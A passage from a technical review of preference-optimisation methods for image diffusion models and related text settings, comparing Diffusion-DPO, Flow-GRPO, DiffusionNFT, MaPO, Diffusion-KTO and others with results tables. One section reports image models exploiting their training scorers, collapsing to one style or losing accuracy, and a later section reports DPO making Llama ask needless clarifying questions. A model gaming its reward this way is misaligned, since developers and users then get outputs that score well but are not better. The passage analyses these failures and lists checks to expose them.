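| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.17 | 0.2288 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-SDPO | 0.2174 | 0.62 | 0.2308 | 1.03 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diffusion-SDPO did much better than Diffusion-DPO but about as well as supervised fine-tuning, possibly because the two are nearly the same on this model. Diffusion-SDPO sets μ to 0.9 here, so λ is only 0.1 when the two prediction errors are equal, and most of the update is then ordinary training on the chosen image. The rejected image's error also fell during training. A fixed λ gave about two thirds of the improvement over Diffusion-DPO in PickScore and HPS, so adapting λ to each pair matters less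 than reducing the rejected image's influence.

The results on SDXL are better evidence for the method, because fine-tuning made that model worse while Diffusion-SDPO slightly improved on Diffusion-DPO. On Ovis-U1, a newer model with 3.6 billion parameters, Diffusion-SDPO raised HPS from 0.2986 to 0.3082, compared with 0.2997 after ordinary DPO, but the GenEval score stayed at 0.89.

The guarantee holds only for a very small step of plain gradient descent on one pair at one noise level. Each real update combined 2,048 pairs, so learning from one pair could still raise the error on another. The low-compute formula also ignores how the parameters produce the predictions, and Fu and colleagues had to find a suitable μ for each model by experiment. A low error on the chosen images helps only if those images are good, which is doubtful when SDXL is trained on Pick-a-Pic.

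### How guidance changes the result

Most image generators use classifier-free guidance, a setting that strengthens the prompt's influence. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt (ε_c) and once with an empty prompt (ε_∅), and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

With w = 1, only the prediction with the prompt counts. Fu and colleagues used 7.5, a common value, in their tests. Higher weights make the image follow the prompt more closely, but too high a weight makes it harsh and oversaturated.

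The Diffusion-DPO loss uses predictions without guidance, so it doesn't measure what the sampler will do with them. If training changes the two predictions by d_c and d_∅, the guided prediction changes by

$$w\,d_c - (w-1)\,d_\varnothing$$

With a guidance weight of w = 7.5, guidance multiplies the change from training by 7.5 if training affects only the prediction with the prompt, but leaves it the same size if the predictions with and without the prompt shift equally. A trained model's images can therefore look fine at one guidance weight and oversaturated at another.

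*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* turns guidance into a way of applying preferences. Its first method, preference-guided diffusion (PGD), treats the DPO-trained model like the prediction with a prompt and the original model like the one without:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{ref}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{DPO}} - \epsilon_{\text{ref}})$$

Setting w = 0 gives the original model, w = 1 gives the DPO-trained one, and larger values exaggerate DPO's changes. Developers can therefore stop training before the model overfits and use a larger w during generation to strengthen the effect. In a toy experiment with points in eight clusters, four of them preferred, long DPO training made the model overfit and lose some of the clusters, while PGD largely avoided this.

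The second method, contrastive PGD, fine-tunes one copy of the model on the chosen images and another on the rejected ones, then guides the original model with the difference between their predictions. It doesn't use the DPO loss, and neither copy is trained to increase a denoising error, so the failure described above can't arise during training.

These are average win rates against the original models, over six automatic scorers and two sets of prompts:

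| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 63.8 | 65.2 |
| PGD | 63.7 | 70.3 |
| Contrastive PGD | 68.8 | 70.8 |

PGD was no better than Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the paper describes both of its methods as consistently better. Gentler training may explain part of the advantage on SDXL, because the Diffusion-DPO models used for comparison were public releases trained with much larger learning rates. In the paper's plots of score against diversity, guided models could do better than Diffusion-DPO on both. The guidance weight, w, still has to be chosen carefully, since SDXL's scores rose until w was about 6 and then fell. PGD doubles generation time because it runs two models, but the researchers were able to train a single model to imitate the guided predictions of contrastive PGD.

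### Good scores for bad or identical images

A model can also learn to exploit the scorer it trains on. The clearest examples come from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, an online method that applies GRPO to flow-matching image models. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the table, DeQA is an automatic measure of image quality that none of the runs trained on:

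| Reward and penalty | Score used as reward | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 (GenEval), 21.72 (PickScore) | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval, KL penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore, KL penalty | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

With GenEval as the reward, the model learned to include the right objects equally well with and without the KL penalty, but without it the pictures became much worse as measured by the other scorers. With PickScore as the reward, every score in the table improved even without the penalty, but the images converged on a single style, and different random noise produced nearly the same picture. The scores don't measure this loss of variety because each is computed from a single image. The KL penalty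 prevented the collapse but required longer training.

Training for looks can also make a model less accurate. In *DiffusionNFT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Flow-GRPO's published models and found that the one trained on PickScore got 54% on GenEval, compared with 63% for the original model.

The problem also occurs without online training. Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, left the model unchanged and used PickScore's gradient to steer the image as it formed. Weak steering made little difference, and strong steering filled the picture with artifacts. DPO can inherit a scorer's faults when the scorer labels its training pairs. If a scorer overrates saturated colours, for example, saturated images will win more of the pairs, and the model will learn to make them. The same scorer will then rate the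 trained model's images more highly, whether or not people like them.

### Checks that expose these failures

| Failure | How it shows | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Both denoising errors rise | The margin grows while images become saturated or develop odd textures | Plot the two errors separately on held-out pairs |
| Lost diversity | Different noise gives nearly the same picture | Make several images per prompt and measure how much they differ |
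| Over-optimised scorer | The training score rises but people see no improvement | Use scorers that played no part in training, and blind human comparisons |
| Weaker match to the prompt | Attractive images have missing or miscounted objects | Run an object-level test such as GenEval |
| Poorly matched guidance | Quality changes sharply with the guidance weight | Compare models at several weights |

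Human raters should see several images per prompt, because a model that always makes the same attractive picture could win most comparisons between single images. Scorers trained on similar human choices are also a weak check on one another, because they may share biases.

Object-level tests lose much of their value once developers train on them, so Liu and colleagues also tested Flow-GRPO on 20 kinds of object that weren't in its training prompts. Accuracy rose from 64% to 90%. After training on prompts for two to four objects, the model drew five or six objects correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. This is good evidence that it learned more than the test's prompts. But the study had no human raters, so it doesn't show that people prefer the results.

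### What the alternatives need

This table compares Diffusion-DPO with two online methods and with D2PO, a 2026 method that adjusts only the sampler:

| Method | Needs | Changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | Labelled pairs | The model | About 230 GPU hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Flow-GRPO | A scorer and prompts | The model | 24 GPUs, over 5,000 updates for GenEval |
| DiffusionNFT | A scorer and prompts | The model | 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO |
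| D2PO | Prompts | The sampler's settings | Trains about two numbers per denoising step |

The figure for Diffusion-DPO comes from *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, whose own method took 23 hours, a tenth as long. The times aren't directly comparable because the models and goals differ.

### Flow-GRPO and online DPO

For each prompt, Flow-GRPO makes 24 images and turns each image's score R into an advantage:

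$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

It then makes the denoising steps that led to above-average images more likely and the others less likely. This requires some randomness in the steps, so Liu and colleagues add noise to the normally deterministic sampler and correct its direction to keep the overall distribution of images the same. They use 10 steps per image during training and 40 afterwards. The 10-step images are visibly worse, but the method needs only their relative scores. Using fewer steps made training more than four times as fast. Besides the gain on GenEval, accuracy at writing requested text in an image rose from 59% to 92%.

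The Flow-GRPO study also comes closest to a matched comparison with DPO. Each method used the same group size and the same scorer. DPO paired the best and worst images in each group. Its offline version drew every image from the original model, while its online version updated the generating model every 40 steps. Flow-GRPO did best on both PickScore and GenEval, followed by online DPO, then offline DPO. A very small β could make online DPO collapse.

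This is fairly strong evidence for learning online when a reliable scorer exists. It doesn't show that the GRPO update itself is better for the same amount of computation, because DPO learned from two images in each group of 24 and Flow-GRPO learned from all of them. The comparison also leaves out DPO's main advantage, its ability to use human labels directly.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) compared online and offline DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Online DPO beat the original model 74.9% of the time, averaged over five automatic measures, and offline DPO 65.1%. Supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's chosen images reached 71.4%, higher than offline DPO, although the paper says fine-tuning does worse than preference methods. Online training needs an automatic judge to label its new images, so part of its lead may come from biases the judge shares with the automatic measures.

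### DiffusionNFT

DiffusionNFT also scores groups of new images, but it trains by adding noise to the finished images, as Diffusion-DPO does. It can therefore use any sampler and doesn't have to store the intermediate steps. It rescales each score to a number r between 0 and 1, and its loss for one image is

$$\mathcal{L} = r\,\|v^+ - v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v^- - v\|^2$$

$$v^+ = (1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} + \beta v_\theta, \qquad v^- = (1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} - \beta v_\theta$$

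Here v is the true velocity, v_θ is the prediction of the model in training, and v_old is the prediction of the slightly older model that made the image. With β = 1, v⁺ is the new prediction, and v⁻ is equally far from the old prediction in the opposite direction. Suppose the old prediction is 1.0 and the true value for this image is 1.2. If the image is good (r = 1), the loss is lowest when the new prediction is 1.2. If the image is bad (r = 0), the loss is lowest at 0.8, and if r = 0.5, it is lowest at the old prediction of 1.0.

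A bad image therefore moves the model only a limited distance, whereas the Diffusion-DPO loss keeps falling however large the model's error on the rejected image becomes.

DiffusionNFT still needs low-scoring images. When Zheng and colleagues removed the part of the loss that uses them, rewards collapsed almost immediately. Fine-tuning on chosen images alone works much better for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Pick-a-Pic, probably because many of those images came from models better than Stable Diffusion 1.5, whereas a model trained with DiffusionNFT learns only from its own output.

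DiffusionNFT also trains and generates without classifier-free guidance. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 24% on GenEval without guidance and 63% with it. DiffusionNFT reached 98% without guidance after about 1,000 updates, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 updates to reach 95% with guidance. So training can replace guidance, at least on this test. In a longer recipe with five rewards, the model also improved on three scorers it hadn't trained on. None of the eight scores in that comparison measures diversity.

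Zheng and colleagues compared their method with Flow-GRPO in these experiments, not with DPO. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) also omits a comparison with DPO, on the grounds that DPO learns from existing preferences while the paper's method learns from new scores. It suggests that DPO may be competitive when developers have a large, high-quality dataset, and calls for controlled tests.

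### D2PO

In *D2PO*, Kim, Choi and Han (2026) train only the spacing of the denoising steps and the guidance weight at each step, so that the sampler can make a good image in four to seven steps. The image model stays unchanged.

Kim and colleagues build their preference pairs without human labels. The chosen image comes from the same sampler with twice as many steps, and the rejected one is a degraded copy of the sampler's output, such as a blurred one. The sampler is deterministic, so it has no useful probability for either image. Kim and colleagues instead treat an image as more probable the closer it is to the sampler's output. They measure closeness by adding noise to both images and comparing the frozen model's predictions. These distances replace the log probabilities in the DPO loss.

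The table compares D2PO with LD3, an earlier method that trains a fast sampler to imitate a slower one. Both use Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same numerical solver. FID measures how far the generated images as a group differ from real ones, so lower is better:

| Steps | LD3, HPS | D2PO, HPS | LD3, FID | D2PO, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2191 | 0.2237 | 17.60 | 15.69 |
| 5 | 0.2346 | 0.2385 | 13.59 | 13.38 |
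| 6 | 0.2375 | 0.2482 | 13.10 | 13.54 |
| 7 | 0.2434 | 0.2513 | 12.41 | 12.71 |

D2PO improved both measures at four and five steps, but its FID was slightly worse at six and seven. Kim and colleagues call this the expected result of successful alignment, since the most attractive images needn't resemble the average real one. But a loss of diversity would also raise FID, and stronger guidance can reduce diversity. They would need to measure diversity separately to tell which explanation is right.

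Because D2PO leaves the model unchanged, it can't cause the rising denoising errors that Fu and colleagues found, but it also can't teach the model anything new, such as how to count objects or spell words. Kim and colleagues compared it only with other ways of tuning samplers, so there is no matched comparison with DPO or the online methods. Developers could also use D2PO after DPO or an online method to make the trained model faster.

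## Moving a method from one setting to another

Researchers have moved several preference methods between text, images, languages and user intent. The same formula may not bring the same benefit in a new setting, because suitable data may be lacking or a simpler method may already work as well. The most useful experiments therefore compare the borrowed method with the alternatives on the same data.

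### KTO for images

KTO learns from single outputs marked good or bad. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues adapted it to images as Diffusion-KTO in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024). As in Diffusion-DPO, training works on one denoising step at a time. It maximises σ(u), where u is the step's implicit reward minus a reference point, with the sign reversed if the image is undesirable. The reference point is an average over unrelated images in the same batch, with a minimum of zero. The team set β to 5,000.

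DPO uses log σ(u) instead of σ(u), and this affects how much the model learns from each example:

| u | −4 | 0 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the training step with log σ(u) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Weight on the training step with σ(u) | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

With σ(u), the model learns little from examples it gets badly wrong. This helps if those examples are mislabelled. Li and colleagues tried both functions on images, and σ(u) gave a higher PickScore.

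Diffusion-KTO fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic, counting an image as desirable if it had won at least one comparison. This gave 237,530 desirable images and 690,538 undesirable ones, but 80% of the training examples were desirable. People preferred the results to the original model's images 75% of the time, to supervised fine-tuning's 72% and to Diffusion-DPO's 69%. The study collected only 300 judgments in total, so each figure could be off by about nine points. Diffusion-KTO beat Diffusion-DPO in 74.2% of comparisons on an aesthetic scorer but only 53.2% on CLIP, so its advantage was mostly in appearance.

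Training mainly on desirable images may explain part of that advantage, since fine-tuning on preferred images alone can also beat Diffusion-DPO on this model. But Diffusion-KTO also beat that fine-tuning, which suggests that the undesirable images helped.

However, images were labelled desirable if they beat another image for the same prompt, rather than through ordinary likes and dislikes. With ordinary likes, images of a sunset might get more approval than images of a crowded street simply because sunsets are easier to draw. Comparing two images for the same prompt removes this difference. The experiments show that KTO's loss works for images, but they don't test it on ordinary likes and dislikes, the kind of data that makes KTO attractive.

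### Image training without a reference model

SimPO and ORPO removed the reference model from preference training for text. Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference*, did the same for images. Their team includes all three developers of ORPO, and the new method, MaPO, has a similar structure. It combines ordinary training on the chosen image with a comparison:

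$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaPO}} = e^w - \beta\log\sigma\big(T(\phi^w - \phi^l)\big), \qquad \phi = \frac{e}{\exp(e) - 1}$$

Here e is the denoising error, T is 1,000, and φ falls as the error rises. The team set β to 0.05. In this loss, β is outside the sigmoid and sets how much the comparison counts relative to ordinary training, so its value is not comparable with Diffusion-DPO's 2,500.

MaPO has no reference model, so the weight it gives each comparison depends on the starting errors. Suppose the error is 0.15 on the chosen image and 0.16 on the rejected one. T(φ^w − φ^l) is then about 4.7, the weight on the comparison's gradient is only 0.009, and the step is close to ordinary fine-tuning. If the errors are swapped, the weight is 0.99, and training raises the rejected image's error almost as strongly as it lowers the chosen image's. Diffusion-DPO would start with a weight of 0.50 in both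 cases. An image may have a low error because it contains little detail, so MaPO can treat pairs differently for reasons unrelated to preferences.

Hong and colleagues dropped the reference model because it can hold back learning when the preferred images are unlike what the model normally makes. If the original model gives realistic images a much higher probability than cartoons, Diffusion-DPO's margin in favour of cartoons can grow a lot while realistic images remain more probable.

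To test this, they had SDXL make 1,000 image pairs for each of two styles. For the cartoon set, they added "Disney style animated image" to the prompt for the chosen image and "Realistic 8k image" to the prompt for the rejected one. The training prompt mentioned neither style. GPT-4o then judged which model's images looked more like cartoons and followed the prompt better. MaPO beat both fine-tuning and Diffusion-DPO in at least 73% of comparisons, and in nearly all of them for pixel art. Lowering Diffusion-DPO's β to as little as 50 didn't solve the problem.

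The advantage was much less clear for general preferences. After training on Pick-a-Pic, MaPO had a higher aesthetic score than Diffusion-DPO (6.17 compared with 6.03) and almost the same HPS result, but a lower PickScore (22.5 compared with 22.7). But anonymous voters on Imgsys, a public site for comparing image models, favoured MaPO. It ranked 7th of 25 models in June 2024, while the original SDXL was 18th and Diffusion-DPO 20th. MaPO also took 14.5% less training time and used 17.5% less memory.

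### DPO for a language model that generates by diffusion

LLaDA is a language model with 8 billion parameters that starts with a row of masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. As with image diffusion models, computing the exact probability of its output is impractical. In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced DPO's four log probabilities with estimates of a lower bound, as Diffusion-DPO does for images.

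To make an estimate, they mask a random share of the answer's tokens and measure how well the model predicts them. The estimate is noisy because it depends on how many tokens they mask and which ones. This noise also biases the loss. Suppose the true margin is 1, but the estimate is equally likely to be 4 or −2. The loss at the true margin is 0.31, but the average loss over the two estimates is 1.07. The average weight on the training step is 0.45 instead of 0.27.

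Zhu and colleagues reduce the noise in three ways. They average eight samples for each estimate, mask a different share of the tokens in each sample, and use the same masked texts for the trained and reference models. Because the texts are the same, much of the noise cancels when they subtract one model's estimate from the other's. Diffusion-DPO already gives both models the same noisy image for this reason.

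The table shows what each change contributed. The variance measures how much the estimated margin changes between sets of random masks. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, HumanEval tests programming, and Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers.

| Training | Variance | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 10.0 |
| 1 sample | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
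| 4 samples, same share masked | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4 samples, different shares | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 4 samples, different shares, separate masks for each model | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |
| 8 samples, different shares | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |

Increasing the number of samples from one to eight raised the maths score by 3.2 points. Using separate masks for the two models made the variance about a thousand times larger, but lowered the maths score by only 0.8 points and gave the best Arena-Hard result. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate masks may expose the model to more varied data. Reducing variance usually helped, but other factors also affected the scores.

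It is also hard to tell how much of the overall gain came from comparing answers. The team had replaced some of the chosen answers in the 350,000 training pairs with ones from stronger models. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers might have produced part of the improvement, but the study didn't test this. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, fell from 37.0 to 35.7.

The team set β to 0.2, close to the usual value for text, because the estimates are on the same scale as log probabilities. Training with eight samples takes about eight times as much compute. Researchers could try the same idea on images by averaging over several noise levels for each pair before applying the sigmoid.

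### Personal preferences in images

Work on text models dealt with conflicting preferences by giving the model more information about the user. *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to images. Its method, PPD, gives a vision-language model a few of a user's past choices and turns the output of that model into an embedding of the user's taste. The image model receives the embedding through extra cross-attention layers, alongside the prompt, and is trained with a form of the Diffusion-DPO loss. One image model can therefore serve many users, including new ones.

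With as few as four past choices from a new user, PPD beat the original model, Stable Cascade, 76% of the time when GPT-4o judged which image suited the user better. This figure reflects any general improvement in the images as well as personalisation, because preference training can make images more attractive to everyone.

A later method, *PIPE*, describes each user as a mixture of a few basic types and also trains with Diffusion-DPO. It reports win rates of 66.2% against the original SDXL and 63.2% against PPD. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these figures imply that PPD would beat SDXL only about 53% of the time. This is much weaker than PPD's own result, although the two studies may have used different models and judges.

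Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, provide clearer evidence that individual taste is predictable. They score images on 50 visual dimensions and give each user a set of weights:

$$r_u(c,x) = \lambda_u^\top s(c,x), \qquad \lambda_u = G + b_u$$

Here s holds the scores for image x and prompt c, G is the set of weights that all users share, and b_u is user u's difference from those shared weights. A penalty keeps b_u small when a user has made few choices. For users with 31 to 60 training pairs, this method predicted 77.1% of their other choices, compared with 69.3% when using the same weights for everyone.

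Bai and colleagues leave the image model unchanged and search for starting noise that produces an image with a high personal score, instead of using DPO to make the images. The results beat unpersonalised images 63.0% of the time. Here too, some of the gain may come from images that most people would like, because the 50 scores also reflect general preferences.

*Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization* extends personal preference training to editing. It connects users in a graph so that the model can learn from people with similar tastes. For text, *PRISM-X* (2026) compares ordinary DPO, trained on all users' pairs together, with a model that learns an embedding for each user. This kind of comparison can distinguish gains from personalisation from more general gains.

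### Ambiguous references in five languages

*It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025) combines user intent with multilingual training. Its test conversations first mention several things, such as a helicopter, an owl and a drum. The user then asks, "Why can it fly?", which could refer to the helicopter or the owl. A response counts as correct if it asks which one the user means, gives an answer that depends on the meaning, or explains both.

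One study trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on 1,388 preference pairs in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Chinese. The rejected responses were Llama's own mistakes, and the chosen ones came from other models. The study kept β at 0.1, a common value for English text. Almost all the training questions were about flying, while the test questions were about other properties, such as being able to swim or being made of wood.

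The share of correct responses rose from 13.5% to 96.4%, and from 13.8% to 91.6% when the user asked for simple language. Ellinger and Groh describe the results as consistent across languages. They give exact figures by language for a second test, which asks for the meaning of a word that has several. The table shows how often the model gave more than one meaning or pointed out the ambiguity:

| Request | English | French | Arabic | Russian | Chinese |
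|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before DPO | 97.0 | 15.2 | 10.6 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Ordinary, after DPO | 97.6 | 97.9 | 93.8 | 99.6 | 84.5 |
| Simple language, before DPO | 64.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 7.8 |
| Simple language, after DPO | 61.0 | 73.1 | 71.7 | 79.1 | 64.3 |

Llama already handled ordinary requests well in English, so training may have extended this behaviour to the other languages. The improvement is large, and the model hadn't trained on this task.

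In all five languages, the training also made the model much more likely to ask or hedge unnecessarily, when only one of the things mentioned fitted the question. Its responses still counted as correct, because the scoring always accepts a clarifying question. A model that asked for clarification every time would score 100% on both kinds of question. The main result therefore shows that DPO made Llama stop guessing, but not that Llama learned to tell when a question is ambiguous.

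An automatic judge scored the responses. It agreed with a human on 98% of classifications in English, but the team didn't check it in the other languages.

### Image prompts in other languages

Neither the Diffusion-KTO study nor the MaPO study compares prompts in different languages, so they don't show whether preference training on English prompts also improves images for prompts in other languages, such as Swahili.

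Preference pairs should be easier to translate for images than for text. Only the prompt needs translating. The two images and the label can stay the same, so neither output would contain traces of translation. But preferences can depend on culture, so an English speaker's choice between two pictures of a wedding may be a poor guide to what someone in another country had in mind.

A useful experiment would be to train one model on English prompts and another on translated ones, then ask speakers of each language to compare the models' images. The results would also depend on how well the image model already handled the language. If it can't match a Swahili word to the right object, training it to produce images people find attractive won't help much.

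### What carried over

In the table below, "changed" means that researchers modified a part of the method when they carried it over. "Untested" means that the named study kept a setting without trying alternatives.

| Part of the method | Many languages | User intent | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Carried over | Carried over | Changed: denoising errors replace log probabilities |
| Source of pairs | Changed: translation, or labels based on English | Changed: simulated conversations and complaints | Changed: comparisons of finished images |
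| On-policy sampling | Carried over | Changed: the model takes part in whole conversations | Carried over |
| Reference model | Carried over | Changed: A-IPO also gives it the inferred intent | Carried over, though MaPO works without it |
| Value of β | Untested: Ellinger and Groh kept 0.1 | Untested: same study | Changed: usually in the thousands |
| Evaluation | Changed: must also check the language of the answer | Changed: simulated users judge the outcome | Changed: image scorers and object tests |

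The DPO loss needed the fewest changes for text, but the source of preference pairs changed in every setting. That change makes results hard to transfer, because a gain found with one kind of pair may disappear with another.

The table records what researchers used, not what improved the results. The Diffusion-KTO and MaPO studies compare each method with fine-tuning and Diffusion-DPO on the same dataset, so they provide some evidence that the new loss helped. The LLaDA experiments show that better probability estimates usually help, but they don't show that DPO was better than fine-tuning. Ellinger and Groh compare their model with the original Llama and several others, so their gain could have come partly from imitating the chosen responses.

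### When one side has a built-in advantage

Researchers in all three settings often give one output an advantage and assume it is better, instead of asking anyone to compare the two. For example, they may start from the model's English answer, tell a model the user's intent before it writes the chosen answer, or take the chosen image from a better generator.

This works if the advantage mostly produces the qualities developers want. But the chosen outputs may also share a feature unrelated to quality, and DPO doesn't distinguish that feature from the desired qualities.

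Language imbalance driven rewarding, whose chosen Spanish answers are all translations, shows how strong this effect could be. GPT-4 agreed with only 57% of those labels. If a model could detect the quality that GPT-4 judges but not whether an answer was translated, the loss would be lowest at a margin of log(0.57/0.43), or about 0.28. If it could also detect translations, it could get every label right, and the loss would keep falling as the margin grew. Training would therefore push the model much more strongly towards a translated style than towards better answers.

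The needless questions in Ellinger and Groh's study probably have a similar cause. The rejected responses had to be incorrect, and clarifying questions always counted as correct, so a clarifying question could never be a rejected response. Among the training pairs with ambiguous questions and no request for simple language, 303 of the 883 chosen responses (34%) were plain answers. After training, plain answers made up only 3.7% of the model's responses to such questions.

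The training data had few examples that could correct this, since only nine pairs involved questions with one clear meaning. Llama had rarely answered those questions incorrectly, so there were few mistakes to use as rejected responses. Ellinger and Groh recommend adding more unambiguous questions. For this to work, some pairs would need a plain answer as the chosen response and a needless question as the rejected one.

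Sometimes developers want the model to learn the feature that the chosen images share. In MaPO's cartoon pairs, every chosen image is a cartoon, and the aim is to make cartoons. Li and colleagues trained Diffusion-KTO to make redder images by marking red-tinted copies as desirable and the originals as undesirable. The model learned to add red while changing little else.

*ColorFLUX* pairs natural photographs with altered copies. Li and colleagues warn that if the difference is too obvious, the model may learn only to avoid extreme colours and miss smaller improvements. They therefore train it in two stages, first on heavily altered copies and then on milder ones. The black-and-white input comes from the altered copy, so the model also has to correct faded brightness instead of copying it.

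Developers can reduce side effects by giving both answers the same advantage. CroCo and implicit cross-lingual rewarding do this by using one model to write both. IOPO goes further by pairing instructions so that each answer is chosen once and rejected once, so no feature of the answer alone can predict the label.

A simple check is to train a classifier to pick the chosen output without seeing the prompt. On IOPO's pairs, it should be right half the time. If it does much better on pairs meant to teach user intent, the model may be able to learn the labels without using the prompt. One answer may be better written whatever the prompt, so high accuracy isn't always a problem. Developers then need to look at which features the classifier uses. If it relies on an unwanted feature, limiting the rejected image's influence, as Diffusion-SDPO does, wouldn't solve the problem, because the model would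 still learn that feature from the chosen images.
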